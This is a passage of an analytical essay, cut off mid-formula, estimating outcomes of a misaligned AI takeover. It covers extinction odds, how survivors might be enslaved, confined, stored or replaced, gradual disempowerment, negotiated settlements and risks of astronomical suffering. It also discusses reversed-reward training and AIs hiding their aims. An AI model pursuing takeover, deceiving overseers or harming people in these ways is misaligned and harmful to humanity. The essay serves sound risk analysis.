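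Soares rejects nearly all of this. He argues that the AI would spare people only if it expected to end up with more of what it wanted, so someone would have to give it something in return. He sees little reason to think that anyone would do so for humans in particular. A simulator might just as well reward an AI for building giant gold obelisks. He also expects a superintelligence to work out that it is in the real world, which contains far more computing power than a simulation could fake. He suspects that surviving humans in other branches are too rare to offer enough. If success required 75 coin flips to go the right way, the successful branches would have a combined weight of about one in 4 × 10²². The reachable universe has roughly 2 × 10²¹ stars, so everything the survivors owned would not be enough to trade for one star.

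But we don't know that the odds are that bad. If humanity succeeds in even 1% of branches, the survivors could compensate the AIs in all the others for a year's delay with about one fifty-millionth of their resources. The simulators could also refuse to reward any AI that investigated its surroundings before promising to spare people. A more difficult problem is that nobody alive today can bind their descendants to this trade, and the survivors may decide they have better uses for their resources.

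In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepts that an AI might plausibly sell stored brains to aliens, but he counts this as a kind of afterlife because the people would have died first. Redwood Research would also count them as dead unless they had consented or would accept it on reflection. A commenter on Redwood's notes gives all forms of alien trade together a 5 to 10% chance of providing a motive to preserve humans, and trade with other human branches about 1%.

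These arguments might be right, but there is no experimental evidence for or against them, and they require the AI to take an unusual decision theory seriously. Outside rewards would plausibly motivate about a quarter of the AIs that otherwise have no reason to spare people. Even then, a reward worth a billionth of the universe would not restrain an AI that needed to kill people to be sure of winning.

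### A forecast with two peaks

In a reply to Redwood Research's notes, John Clark Levin argues that a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. Levin thinks people would fight back if they saw the oceans about to boil, and would either stop the AI in time or give it a reason to exterminate them. An AI would kill billions by accident and spare the rest only if it cared enough to avoid human extinction but too little to avoid those deaths.

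Levin also compares societies to patients whose bodies compensate for an illness until they suddenly fail. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they collapse, and then deaths rise steeply. Airliner accidents follow a similar pattern. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly compare what it would give up by sparing humans with the value of distant galaxies. When current models defy people, they are often confused or acting out a malicious character, and a superintelligence in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

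The last point is a useful correction to all the calculations about delay, and it fits the experiments on villainous personas. The airliner comparison is less convincing, because a crash subjects everyone on board to much the same forces at once, whereas an AI could destroy one country's army and leave another country alone. Resistance also matters most before a takeover is complete, since afterwards people who have lost all their power can be confined instead of killed.

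Levin gives a 29% chance that humanity is wiped out or reduced to a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% die. These figures do not assume a takeover. If there is one, Levin's expected death toll is about 89% of people.

The figures fit together if the first two groups, which make up 29% and 8% of all futures, are the takeovers. If half the people die on average in the 8% group, expected deaths across all futures are 29 + 4 = 33%, and 33 divided by 37 is 89%. So Levin seems to treat the remaining 63% as futures without a takeover. Given a takeover, the chance of extinction or a tiny remnant would be 29 out of 37, or 78%, and the chance of something in between would be 22%. The forecast for a takeover would then have no peak at few deaths, which makes it much grimmer than it first appears. It also can't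 be compared directly with Redwood Research's 25% chance of extinction, because Levin groups a small surviving remnant with extinction.

### The input that matters most

The chance that an AI has its own motive to spare people depends on what kind of goal it has. The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of that chance, counting only motives that concern the people alive at the time.

| Hypothesis | Probability given takeover | Chance of its own motive to spare living people |
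|---|---|---|
| One simple alien goal | 18% | 5% |
| Many strange goals | 25% | 40% |
| Distorted human goals | 33% | 60% |
| Reward or its proxies | 23% | 25% |

A simple alien goal would almost never involve people. A patchwork of goals is more likely to include them, and goals learned from human writing are more likely still, although some of those would favour substitutes for humans. A system whose goal is praise might keep people to provide it, but one whose goal is a high number on a counter would not. The weighted average chance of survival across these cases is a little over a third. If outside rewards give the system a motive to keep humans alive in a quarter of the remaining cases, the total is about half, compared with 85% in the notes by Redwood Research.

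The next table repeats that calculation with different inputs. It treats the three routes as independent, which gives a slightly lower chance of extinction than adding their probabilities. It also assumes that the chance of extinction from the takeover itself rises with the number of people the takeover kills and that, as in the original figures, three fifths of the cases in which industry kills most people end in extinction.

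| Inputs | Extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's figures | 22% | 51% |
| Some motive to spare people: 50% instead of 85% | 37% | 65% |
| Some motive to spare people: 12.5% instead of 85% | 53% | 81% |
| A motive fails: 30% of the time instead of 15% | 29% | 57% |
| The takeover itself kills 5% instead of 25% | 19% | 38% |
| The takeover itself kills 50% instead of 25% | 27% | 67% |
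| An active wish to kill is twice as likely | 26% | 55% |
| Motive 50% and failure 30% together | 41% | 69% |

The last row uses the values that seem most reasonable here, and gives about a 40% chance of extinction and an expected death toll of about 70% of people. The violence of the takeover affects expected deaths about as much as the motive does, but the motive has by far the largest effect on the chance of extinction. Lowering the 85% value to 12.5%, the middle of the range that one commenter on the notes would accept, raises the chance of extinction from 22% to 53% with every other input unchanged.

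## Judging how surviving humans would live

By the estimate above, about 60% of takeovers would leave at least some humans alive. How they would live depends on why the AI kept them. It might need their work, or confine them to stop them from threatening it. It might store them as specimens or as something to trade. It might want beings similar to them but not quite the same. Or it might let them live well but ignore their opinions. A single takeover could involve several of these situations in turn.

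### Working for an AI without enough robots

An AI that takes over early could control every computer on Earth and still need humans to dig ore, lay cables and build the first robot factories. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage in "Race", one of the two endings to its fictional timeline. In that ending, America and China set up special economic zones with few regulations, where a misaligned system called Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart plan production. Workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere come for enormous salaries. Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, specifying every detail of each factory. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. A year later humans are obsolete, and they can sell the robot economy little except old equipment for scrap.

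Nobody in that story has to force people to work, but another AI might. Thompson's argument about autocrats implies that a patient AI would even educate the people it enslaved, but only while it needed their output.

A misaligned superintelligence might not need human workers for long. Suppose robot production starts at a million a month and doubles every year, and each robot replaces one worker. Robots would outnumber the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers in the ninth year. If production doubled every three months, they would outnumber workers in less than three years.

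Human labour is no longer needed once a machine costs less to run than a person costs to feed. A person uses about 100 watts of food energy, day and night. Crops usually turn less than 1% of the sunlight on a field into food, while a solar panel turns about 20% into electricity. If covered with solar panels, a field that feeds one person could therefore supply a machine with at least 2,000 watts.

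### What comparative advantage guarantees

Even if people can find work when machines are better at everything, as many economists would argue from comparative advantage, they may not earn much. The law of comparative advantage guarantees only that both sides can gain from trade, not how much either will earn.

Suppose a robot and a person can each do two jobs.

| | Chip designs per hour | Crates of scrap sorted per hour |
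|---|---|---|
| Robot | 100 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

In the time each takes to sort one crate, the robot could make five designs and the person only half a design. The person can sort 20 crates in a ten-hour day, which frees the robot for an hour to make 100 more designs. If the robot gives the person 60 designs for the day's sorting, it gains 40, and the person gets 60 instead of the ten they could have made alone.

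That may be a very good wage while robots are scarce. If each design is worth $10 to the AI, the freed hour is worth $1,000, and the AI would pay almost that much for it. But if the AI can later run as many extra robots as it likes for $1 an hour each, it will pay at most $1 for a day's sorting, because an extra robot could do the same work in an hour. If food and shelter cost $5 a day, the person starves, even though trade still leaves both sides better off than they would be without it.

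Comparative advantage also doesn't protect what people own. If the person lives on a plot where solar panels would earn the AI $20 a day, the AI gains up to $1 a day by trading with them and $20 by evicting them.

Charles Dillon points out in *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* that economics doesn't guarantee a job for everyone who wants one, or wages above any given level. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* notes that about a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished today, although comparative advantage applies to them too. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) accepts that two centuries of automation raised average wages, but warns that a technology able to replace workers in every task may break the pattern.

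Dillon expects some jobs, such as those in sport, entertainment and companionship, to survive because customers want a human to do them. After a takeover, these jobs would survive only if those customers still had an income or the AI itself wanted human company.

### What would make enslavement last

People who study the question seldom expect a superintelligence to keep humans enslaved for long, mainly because robots would soon be better than slaves at everything. In Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* (2026), the biophysicist Gregory Stock also argues that a superintelligence has no need to enslave people who already serve it willingly.

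Slavery could last longer if the AI could not build good replacements, perhaps because the fighting had destroyed the world's few advanced chip factories. That would probably prolong it by years rather than centuries. Slavery could also last longer if the AI did not trust its own machines. Thompson cites an argument by the economist Gans that a paperclip maximiser might hold back from seizing everything because it could not control the AIs it delegated the job to. Such an AI might prefer human workers, who are less capable and so less dangerous. But a superintelligence could presumably build robots too simple to rebel.

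Lasting slavery would most plausibly come from an AI that values having servants as an end in itself. Distorted human goals could include this desire, particularly if the AI has acquired something like the character of a villain who enjoys domination. The resources needed to feed slaves would then matter little to it, and the slavery could last as long as the AI did.

### Confinement

An AI that no longer needed workers might still confine people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Killing everyone would also prevent that, so the AI would choose confinement only if it also had some goal of keeping people alive.

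The AI would probably forbid chip factories and large computers, which would leave people with roughly 1940s technology, plus any medicine it chose to supply. It would have to watch everyone, because a single hidden workshop could matter. It would also have to limit births if the territory were fixed, since a population growing 1% a year doubles in 70 years.

How much territory humans kept would depend on how much the AI cared about them. It might leave them the whole Earth, or it might boil the oceans and keep people in a sealed shelter, a possibility Redwood Research mentions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* includes a "zookeeper" AI, whose captives feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

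Confinement could last as long as the AI had its motive for keeping people. They would become less of a threat as its industry spread to other stars, because a rival that started on Earth would be too far behind to catch up. But an AI that cared only about their survival would gain nothing by relaxing the rules.

### Storage

An AI might want the information in people without wanting them to have lives. In the "Race" ending of *AI 2027*, the AI kills people, and robots scan their brains and keep the copies for study or revival, along with the genomes of animals and plants; according to a footnote, arguably only a few people have died.

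An AI that kept humans for scientific reasons would not need to keep everyone, since it could learn most of what there is to know about human minds from a modest sample. If it wanted to trade humans to aliens, it would have more reason to store the whole population, in case the aliens cared about individuals. According to the scenario, there are theoretical reasons to expect no aliens within about fifty million light years. The AI's probes would therefore travel for at least fifty million years before meeting any, and the AI would have no reason to keep eight billion people awake during that time.

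Stored people would have no lives unless somebody revived them. Storage takes few resources and could last almost indefinitely, which makes it attractive to an AI with only a slight motive to preserve people. But it would not be a success for anyone who hopes for survival in the ordinary sense.

### Humans remade to suit a goal

In *AI 2027*, after humanity dies, the AI covers Earth with laboratories and data centres and engineers creatures that are to humans roughly what corgis are to wolves. These creatures sit in offices all day, read about the AI's progress and excitedly approve of it. The AI serves the goals of an earlier system, Agent-4, whose training left it with a tangle of drives towards research, knowledge and power. Approval from something like a human satisfies some of those drives.

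Real people would be a poor source of approval for such a system. They get bored, disagree with one another and might object to what it had done to humanity. The system could breed people to replace them, or alter existing people so drastically that Redwood Research would count them as dead.

This outcome could last longer than any of the others, because the creatures would be part of the AI's final goal. An AI that keeps humans as workers will stop keeping them when robots improve, and one that keeps them as hostages may eventually trade them away. An AI that wants approval for its own sake has no such reason to get rid of the creatures that provide it. People who think training produces distorted human goals or a desire for praise have reason to take this outcome seriously, though no one can predict which human features the AI would keep. In the scenario, the approving creatures occupy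 only a small part of a world devoted mostly to research.

### Comfort without a say

The most pleasant form of survival is a comfortable life with no influence over the future. An AI might allow it because it cared somewhat about people's wishes, or because keeping them happy was the easiest way to keep them quiet. The second motive explains the comfortable period in the scenario *AI 2027*. In late 2029 most diseases have cures, nearly everyone either receives a luxurious basic income or goes through the motions of a job, and political leaders still appear to lead. Within months, the robot economy has filled the available land. The AI builds around human settlements for about three months, then decides that people are too much in the way and kills them.

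If humans live comfortably only because an AI tolerates them, that comfort can end suddenly. It would be more secure if the AI valued human lives for their own sake. The Future of Life Institute's list also includes a gentler ending, in which people come to see AIs as worthy descendants and accept being replaced by them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could reach much the same position without any AI seizing power. They start from the fact that economies and governments serve people largely because they need them. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

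If AIs could do all this work better and at lower cost, companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to companies that did not. Wages would fall, so people would have less power as customers. A state that got its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to resist. All of this could happen without anyone plotting it, even if every AI did what its owner asked.

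Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, or even get richer, but control a shrinking share of the economy. If human incomes stayed constant while the economy doubled every year, people's share would fall to about a thousandth of its starting level in ten years. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools for their art than ever but little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable. At that point people might resemble cattle on an industrial farm, fed by a system they can't understand or influence.

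Unlike a takeover, gradual disempowerment is not evidence that the AIs have large and lasting ambitions, because obedient AIs with modest goals could also cause it. It also leaves people with votes and property for a time, so they have a chance to change course. The two could still look identical to the people living through them. Someone living on basic income in the 2029 of *AI 2027* could easily think that humanity was gradually losing power when it had already lost it.

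*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these accounts, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while AIs still needed people for some essential work, those people would keep some bargaining power.

### The case for a negotiated settlement

People's comfort would be more secure if they could reach an agreement with the AI. Some optimists expect them to, because unequal species often live together without one destroying the other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young alone because the monkeys help them find rodents. Humans could wipe out bees but protect them for their pollination, and mostly avoid jellyfish. Greater intelligence would make it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also to avoid them or find ways to cooperate.

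Intelligence also makes partners easier to replace, which weakens this argument. People protect bees partly because nobody has a better way to pollinate most crops. A superintelligence that was indifferent to humans could also harm them, just as farmers have cleared the forests where many species lived.

A stronger argument is that fighting wastes resources. Suppose people and an AI are in dispute over 100 units of resources, the AI has a probability p of winning a war for all of them, and the war would use up c units' worth of its own resources. War is then worth 100p − c to the AI, so the most that people can keep in a peaceful deal is

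100 − (100p − c) = 100(1 − p) + c

If the AI has an 80% chance of winning all 100 units and would lose 10 in the fighting, people could keep up to 30. If it has a 99% chance and would lose one unit, they could keep only two. After a complete takeover, the AI is sure to win and would lose almost nothing, so by the same calculation people could keep nearly nothing.

It also shows why an early deal might not hold. An AI that agreed to leave people 30 units could demand a new agreement once it became stronger. Advocates of compromise reply that AIs would want to uphold property rights, since any AI might one day become obsolete and need their protection. Rich societies don't seize the property of everyone over 80, partly because younger people hope to reach that age themselves. This reasoning could restrain a society of many AIs, but a singleton would have no successor to fear unless it built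 one.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue, so that humans and AIs gain more from peace than from attacking each other. They model today's situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000 points, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. A lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim nothing. A treaty against attacking would be useless, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as a trade of computing time for a vaccine. If each deal is worth three points to each side, after 1,667 deals both have more than a lone attack would have given them.

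Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience and suggest that including it would generally just increase the number of deals required. For a sufficiently impatient AI, however, no number would be enough. If it valued each deal 0.1% less than the one before, all future trade would be worth

3 / 0.001 = 3,000

points, well below the 5,000 from an attack. The model also ends when one side attacks. In reality, a victorious AI with enough robots could go on producing whatever it used to buy from people, and would keep their resources as well. Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable for much longer than many expect, through comparative advantage. That would preserve some gain from trade, but the gain could be tiny compared with the value of the land people live on.

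How people would live also depends on how much they ask for. Housing alone would take about a twentieth of the world's ice-free land, even at Bangladesh's population density, and farming now uses about 44% of all habitable land. That much land would be negligible to an AI that owned galaxies, but a lot to one whose industry was still confined to Earth. People would also have the most to offer the AI in that early period, when their needs were hardest for it to ignore.

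So the case for a settlement is strongest before a takeover and very weak afterwards. The AI's earlier promises would then help people only if it valued keeping its word, or if other powerful AIs would punish it for breaking them.

### How the mix would change

The table gives a rough judgement of how survivors would be living at two points in time after takeovers that leave humans in some form. It counts stored minds and altered or replaced humans as survivors, although many people would not.

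| Main form of life | One year after takeover | A century after takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Forced or managed labour | 35% | 5% |
| Confinement | 20% | 35% |
| Storage | 5% | 20% |
| Altered or replaced humans | 5% | 15% |
| Comfort without a say | 35% | 25% |

Labour falls furthest because robots would replace almost all workers, and the remaining 5% covers AIs that want servants for their own sake. Comfort is common at first because an AI that is still building its industry has reason to avoid provoking people, but it becomes less common as that reason disappears. Confinement and storage become more common because they are enough for an AI with only a slight wish to preserve humanity. The figure for comfort depends most on the AI's goal. An AI that respected what living people want for themselves would make comfort much more likely, while one that cared only about the survival of the species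 could be satisfied with a small, closely guarded colony.

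## Estimating the chance of outcomes worse than an empty universe

Some surviving humans could have lives worse than no life at all, for example as slaves of an AI that enjoys domination. An AI could also create new minds that suffer, far more of them than there are people on Earth. If the suffering in that future outweighed everything good in it, an empty universe would have been better.

### What counts as an s-risk

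Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. They start from the common belief that some fates are worse than death. In one study they cite, most of the seriously ill hospital patients thought it would be worse than death to be incontinent, to depend on a feeding tube or to be unable to get out of bed. If one life can be worse than nothing, so can a world made up mostly of such lives. But outsiders can overestimate how bad a life is. People in the slums of Calcutta report less satisfaction than richer people, but more than most observers would guess.

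An amount of suffering that is tiny by cosmic standards would meet this definition. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a trillion of them suffered terribly, that would be ten trillion minds, more than eighty times the number of humans who have ever lived. A future could therefore contain astronomical suffering and still be one most people would welcome.

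For a future to be worse than an empty universe, its suffering must also outweigh its happiness over the whole of its history. How much suffering that takes depends on how the two compare. If a miserable life is k times as bad as a happy life is good, the future is worse than nothing when the share of miserable lives is above

1 / (1 + k)

If k happy lives are needed to make up for one miserable life, a world is worse than an empty universe when more than half of all lives are miserable for k = 1, or just over 1% for k = 99. Some people think no amount of happiness can make up for torture, and on their view a single tortured mind might be enough.

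Whether humans go extinct is a separate question from whether the outcome involves immense suffering. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, an encyclopaedia entry on the online forum LessWrong, gives the examples of an AI that wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations, and an AI that keeps humans as pets without causing immense suffering.

A misaligned AI might create no happy minds, in which case even a little suffering would make the total negative. A universe of squiggles would be worse than an empty one if the machines that built it suffered, even if they used only a billionth of its matter. Weak Dystopia, the category for futures worse than an empty universe but short of the worst possible, therefore covers an enormous range, and we can infer little about how bad the future would be from the probability of the whole category.

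### Workers and simulations

An AI could cause suffering without any interest in it. After a takeover, it would need robots and programs to run its factories and probes. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and Sotala and Gloor suggest it may be the simplest way of guiding it. If robots and programs that feel pain were the most efficient, an AI indifferent to suffering would build them. The writer Brian Tomasik calls such minds "suffering subroutines".

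These workers might feel little joy to balance the pain. Sotala and Gloor borrow a psychological theory in which negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running from danger, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An AI that planned everything centrally would benefit from workers that avoided damage, but it would gain little from their friendships.

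However, the theory describes animals that each have to learn for themselves. An AI could train one worker, switch off its learning and copy it a billion times, and the copies might not need pain. Sotala and Gloor also discuss an argument that people are "not evil, just lazy". Farmers keep animals in terrible conditions because this is the most efficient way to produce meat, and they would stop if growing meat from cells became more efficient. By the same argument, an AI would keep workers that suffer only until it found a more efficient alternative, and a superintelligence should find one sooner than people would. But a great deal of suffering can happen in the meantime. People slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012.

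Workers would probably account for only a small part of what an AI does. Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on takeover, expects only a tiny share of computing power to go towards economic production, whether humans or AIs are in charge. Greenblatt makes this point about where moral value would come from, but such a small share would also limit how much workers could suffer. If an AI used a billionth of the reachable stars to run workers, that would still be two trillion stars, easily enough for an s-risk. But the suffering would be at most a billionth of what the AI could cause if suffering were its goal.

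Simulations are another possible by-product. Besides simulating people, as in Bostrom's mind crime, an AI might simulate the evolution of life to estimate how many alien civilisations it will meet. A faithful simulation would include every animal that starved or was eaten alive. A thousand of them would contain a thousand times the suffering in Earth's history, which would arguably be an s-risk. But an AI that ran simulations only for information would eventually have enough, because the error in an average estimated from random samples shrinks with the square root of their number. Running a hundred times as many simulations would make the estimate only ten times as accurate. The AI could also leave out most of the detail, including whatever makes an animal conscious.

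### Goals that are almost right

An AI whose goal requires minds or living things to exist could cause suffering on a much larger scale, because it would devote far more resources to them. Bostrom calls one version of this failure "flawed realisation", in which the AI's goal mostly matches human values but contains a mistake that ruins the result.

Sotala and Gloor worry about an AI that learns its values from what people have endorsed. In Victorian London, some opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth argued that it could give women improper dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. Many people today still want criminals to suffer. An AI that gave such attitudes too much weight could build a civilisation that resembled ours and was full of suffering.

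*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Jon Leighton and David Veldran, 2026) particularly emphasizes uncontrolled AI that is aligned with flawed values. Such an AI might create many more lives with severe, chronic suffering, or spread factory farming and wild animals. It would not be misaligned in the sense used here if its developers shared those values, but an AI with distorted human goals could do the same things. One that valued wilderness might put a copy of Earth's biosphere around one star in a billion, two trillion copies in all. Someone who thinks that hunger, parasites and predators make most wild animals' lives bad would regard this as a catastrophe, while many nature lovers might be pleased.

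The most dangerous near misses are goals that require a being capable of suffering but don't specify how well it should live. An AI that wanted as many humans as possible, and defined a human by their body and brain, could not remove the capacity for pain. It would also have no reason to spend resources on their comfort when those resources could support more humans. By contrast, an AI that wanted praise from any kind of mind could design admirers that never suffer, and might prefer them because they would complain less.

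### A goal with the sign reversed

An AI that had learned human values in full would also have the information it needed to find the worst world by human standards. If V(w) is how good a world w is by those standards, the AI can search for the world with the highest V, and reversing the sign of V would make the same search find the worst one. Sotala and Gloor report a suggestion by Yudkowsky that developers should never give an AI a complete description of human values. Reversing the goal of an AI that lacked this information would not lead it to a world that people consider worse than death.

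A reversal of this kind has happened in a small experiment. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to write text that people would rate highly. A code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write text that people would rate as badly as possible. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. A reversed reward would normally produce gibberish, but the same bug also affected the part of the training that kept the model close to ordinary English, so the text stayed fluent. The researchers were asleep at the time and found the problem only after training had finished.

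The accident shows that a competent team can reverse a goal by mistake, and that the resulting system can pursue the reversed goal skilfully instead of breaking down. It does not show that a superintelligence is likely to go wrong in this way. The model had no plans for the world, and its worst output was obscene text, not actual suffering. Anyone who read that output would have noticed the fault at once. A superintelligence trained from the start on a reversed reward would be just as conspicuous, because training would reward it for openly behaving terribly. A reversal late in development, in a system that already knew how to hide its aims, would be harder to catch.

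The worst possible future therefore requires several unlikely things. Suppose that 5% of the AIs that take over have learned human values almost completely, that a single change could reverse the goal in half of these, and that this change happens to one in a thousand of those. The chance is then

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.000025

or one in 40,000. Only a partial reversal might be easier. The villainous characters that researchers have found in language models know what hurts people, and in some of their answers they seem to want it.

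### Cruelty and threats

A cruel AI would not need a complete description of human values. Roman crowds watched gladiators die for entertainment, and Sotala and Gloor think later civilisations could accept something similar, using advanced technology to keep the victims alive. An AI that had learned from human writing to enjoy domination could do this without human involvement.

A cruel AI could be an s-risk even if it harmed only the people now alive. If it tortured eight billion people for a million years, that would be 8 × 10¹⁵ person-years of suffering, more than 2,000 times the perhaps 3.5 × 10¹² person-years that everyone in history has lived. This would still be negligible compared with the suffering a cruel AI could cause if it wanted as many victims as possible. Most human cruelty is directed at particular people, for revenge or to maintain status, and an AI with a distorted copy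 of that cruelty might be satisfied with a limited number of victims.

An AI might also create suffering minds to threaten someone who cares about them. A single AI in control of Earth would have nobody nearby to threaten, so this would mostly happen if there were rival AIs or aliens. Redwood Research mentions threats as one reason an AI might do something to living people, and thinks they would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. Sotala and Gloor discuss giving AIs a simple backup goal in case their main goal fails, but warn that if the backup goal were reducing suffering, other superintelligences could create suffering to force the AI to obey them.

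### Why partial success can raise both tails

The very best and very worst futures mostly require an AI whose goal involves minds. An AI whose only goal is to make squiggles produces neither, apart from whatever its workers and simulations feel.

| What the AI's goal involves | A good result | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to do with minds | Squiggles and no experience | Squiggles built by workers that suffer |
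| Minds, with something important wrong | A strange civilisation of some worth | Vast numbers of minds in bad lives |
| Human values, almost exactly | Close to the best possible future | A reversed goal, close to the worst |

Partly successful alignment work might replace an AI that ignores minds with one that cares about them in a slightly wrong way. Suppose, for illustration, that this raises the chance of a very good future from 1% to 20% and the chance of a very bad one from 1% to 8%. Those are increases of 19 and 7 percentage points, so the change is worthwhile only if a bad future is less than about 2.7 times as bad as a good one is good. A classical utilitarian might accept the change, but someone who gives suffering ten times the weight would prefer the AI that ignores minds.

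It is uncertain whether AI safety work has this effect. Sotala and Gloor expect general alignment research to reduce s-risks, since few people want anyone to suffer and a fully aligned superintelligence could stop others from causing suffering. But that argument assumes alignment succeeds completely. If it succeeds only partly, the effect depends a lot on the method. Teaching an AI every detail of human values creates more opportunities for a near miss than teaching it to carry out one limited task and stop. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* recommends research into AI designs that make near misses or destructive conflicts less likely. Such designs could prevent some of the worst outcomes without making the good ones less likely.

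The puzzle also affects what we can infer from today's models about the aftermath of a takeover. Their humanlike preferences make squiggles less likely but near misses and cruelty more likely.

### Few published probabilities

Soares puts the probability of Strong Dystopia, a future about as bad as physically possible, at "~0" for a misaligned AI and for each of his other scenarios. By "~0" he means above 0% but below 0.5%. Such a future would require something actively working against human values, and he doubts that a misaligned AI's values would overlap with ours enough for that. His figure does not cover futures that are merely worse than nothing. For a humanity that never builds superintelligence and keeps control of its future, he puts the odds of Weak Dystopia at about one in 73.

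Redwood Research takes a similar view of the extremes. In its notes, it accepts that goals picked up in training could lead to "somewhat net negative universes", but thinks these would probably be much less bad than a universe optimised for suffering. The notes give no separate probability for either outcome.

Sotala and Gloor describe s-risks as comparable to extinction risks in both probability and severity, but they don't put a number on the probability. They count any future with vastly more suffering than Earth has seen, even one with far more happiness than suffering. The comparison is plausible under that definition, but the routes they describe do not show that a universe in which suffering predominates is as likely as extinction.

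According to Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause*, Tomasik thinks there is a 52% chance that human-controlled AI would in expectation lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. This is not a probability of an s-risk, but it shows that someone who cares mainly about suffering can be almost indifferent between human control and an AI takeover. People might spread suffering through space, while an AI might fill space with things that feel nothing.

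Leighton and Veldran's summary gives no probabilities, and only some of the risks it attributes to misaligned AI could be worse than an empty universe. Suffering as a side effect of some other goal could make the future that bad, but "benevolent" elimination of sentient life would leave the universe empty. Leighton and Veldran complain that AI governance has largely overlooked the subject, and *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* makes the same complaint. The scarcity of estimates suggests that they are right.

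### A rough estimate

The next table gives estimates of the chance of a future with vastly more suffering than all of Earth's history, and with more suffering than happiness when the two are weighed equally. The estimates assume a single AI is in charge.

| Hypothesis | Probability given takeover | Suffering as a by-product | Suffering because of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple alien goal | 18% | 8% | 0.5% |
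| Many strange goals | 25% | 6% | 3% |
| Distorted human goals | 33% | 5% | 10% |
| Reward or its proxies | 23% | 8% | 2% |

The 8% for by-products assumes a one in four chance that vast numbers of the AI's workers or simulations are conscious and, if so, a one in three chance that their lives are bad on balance. The figure is lower for goals that might also create happy minds, since their happiness could outweigh the suffering. Distorted human goals have the highest figure in the last column because they are the most likely to involve beings that can suffer and to include cruelty.

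Weighted by the probability of each hypothesis, by-products contribute about 6.4% and goals about 4.6%, for a total of roughly 11%. The total depends heavily on what it takes to be conscious. If very simple programs can suffer, the one-in-four figure for by-products might become three in four, raising the total to about 24%. If suffering requires a special kind of mind that an AI would seldom build by accident, by-products would contribute almost nothing, and the total would fall to about 5%.

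### Small probabilities and enormous stakes

Most of the 11% comes from futures in which suffering takes up a tiny share of the universe. On a scale where −1 is the worst possible future and 0 is an empty one, a future in which suffering workers use a billionth of all resources is no worse than −0.000000001. A future full of minds living bad lives might be −0.001, if the AI gives them a tenth of its resources and they suffer a hundredth as intensely as physics allows.

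The worst possible future is much less likely than either, but an estimator should not simply use the one in 40,000 from the earlier calculation. That calculation could have missed a route. If there is a 5% chance that it did, and a 1% chance of the worst future in that case, the total is

0.95 × 0.000025 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or 0.05%, about twenty times the original figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. It is still well below the 0.5% that Soares treats as roughly zero.

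| Future | Chance given takeover | Badness | Chance × badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-products in a tiny share of the universe | 6.4% | 0.000000001 | Almost nothing |
| Vast numbers of minds in bad lives | 2.3% | 0.001 | 0.000023 |
| The worst possible | 0.05% | 1 | 0.0005 |

The 2.3% is based on the assumption that half of the futures with suffering because of the goal are on this scale. The worst future then accounts for about 96% of the expected badness, although it is more than a hundred times less likely than the by-products. If its probability were ten times lower, it would still account for about two thirds. This is why suffering-focused writers think even small probabilities can dominate the expected badness, and why rounding them to zero is a mistake. But the result therefore also depends almost entirely on the least reliable number in the table.

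An estimator can at least treat both tails the same way. A calculation that may have missed a route to the worst future may also have missed a route to one of the best. If each has a 0.05% chance, and the best is as good as the worst is bad, they cancel out for a classical utilitarian. For someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness, they add up to −0.0045, about 20 times as much as all the futures in the middle row on the same weighting.

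## Allowing for several rival AI systems

The estimates so far assume that a single AI is in charge. If several AIs with different goals held power, the outcome would depend on how they dealt with one another as well as on those goals. They might divide the universe, merge, fight or threaten one another. They might also compete for so long that only what competed best survived.

### Whether one AI would win outright

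When AIs are improving fast, a small lead in time is a large lead in ability. If capability doubles every d months, an AI that is L months ahead is

2^(L/d)

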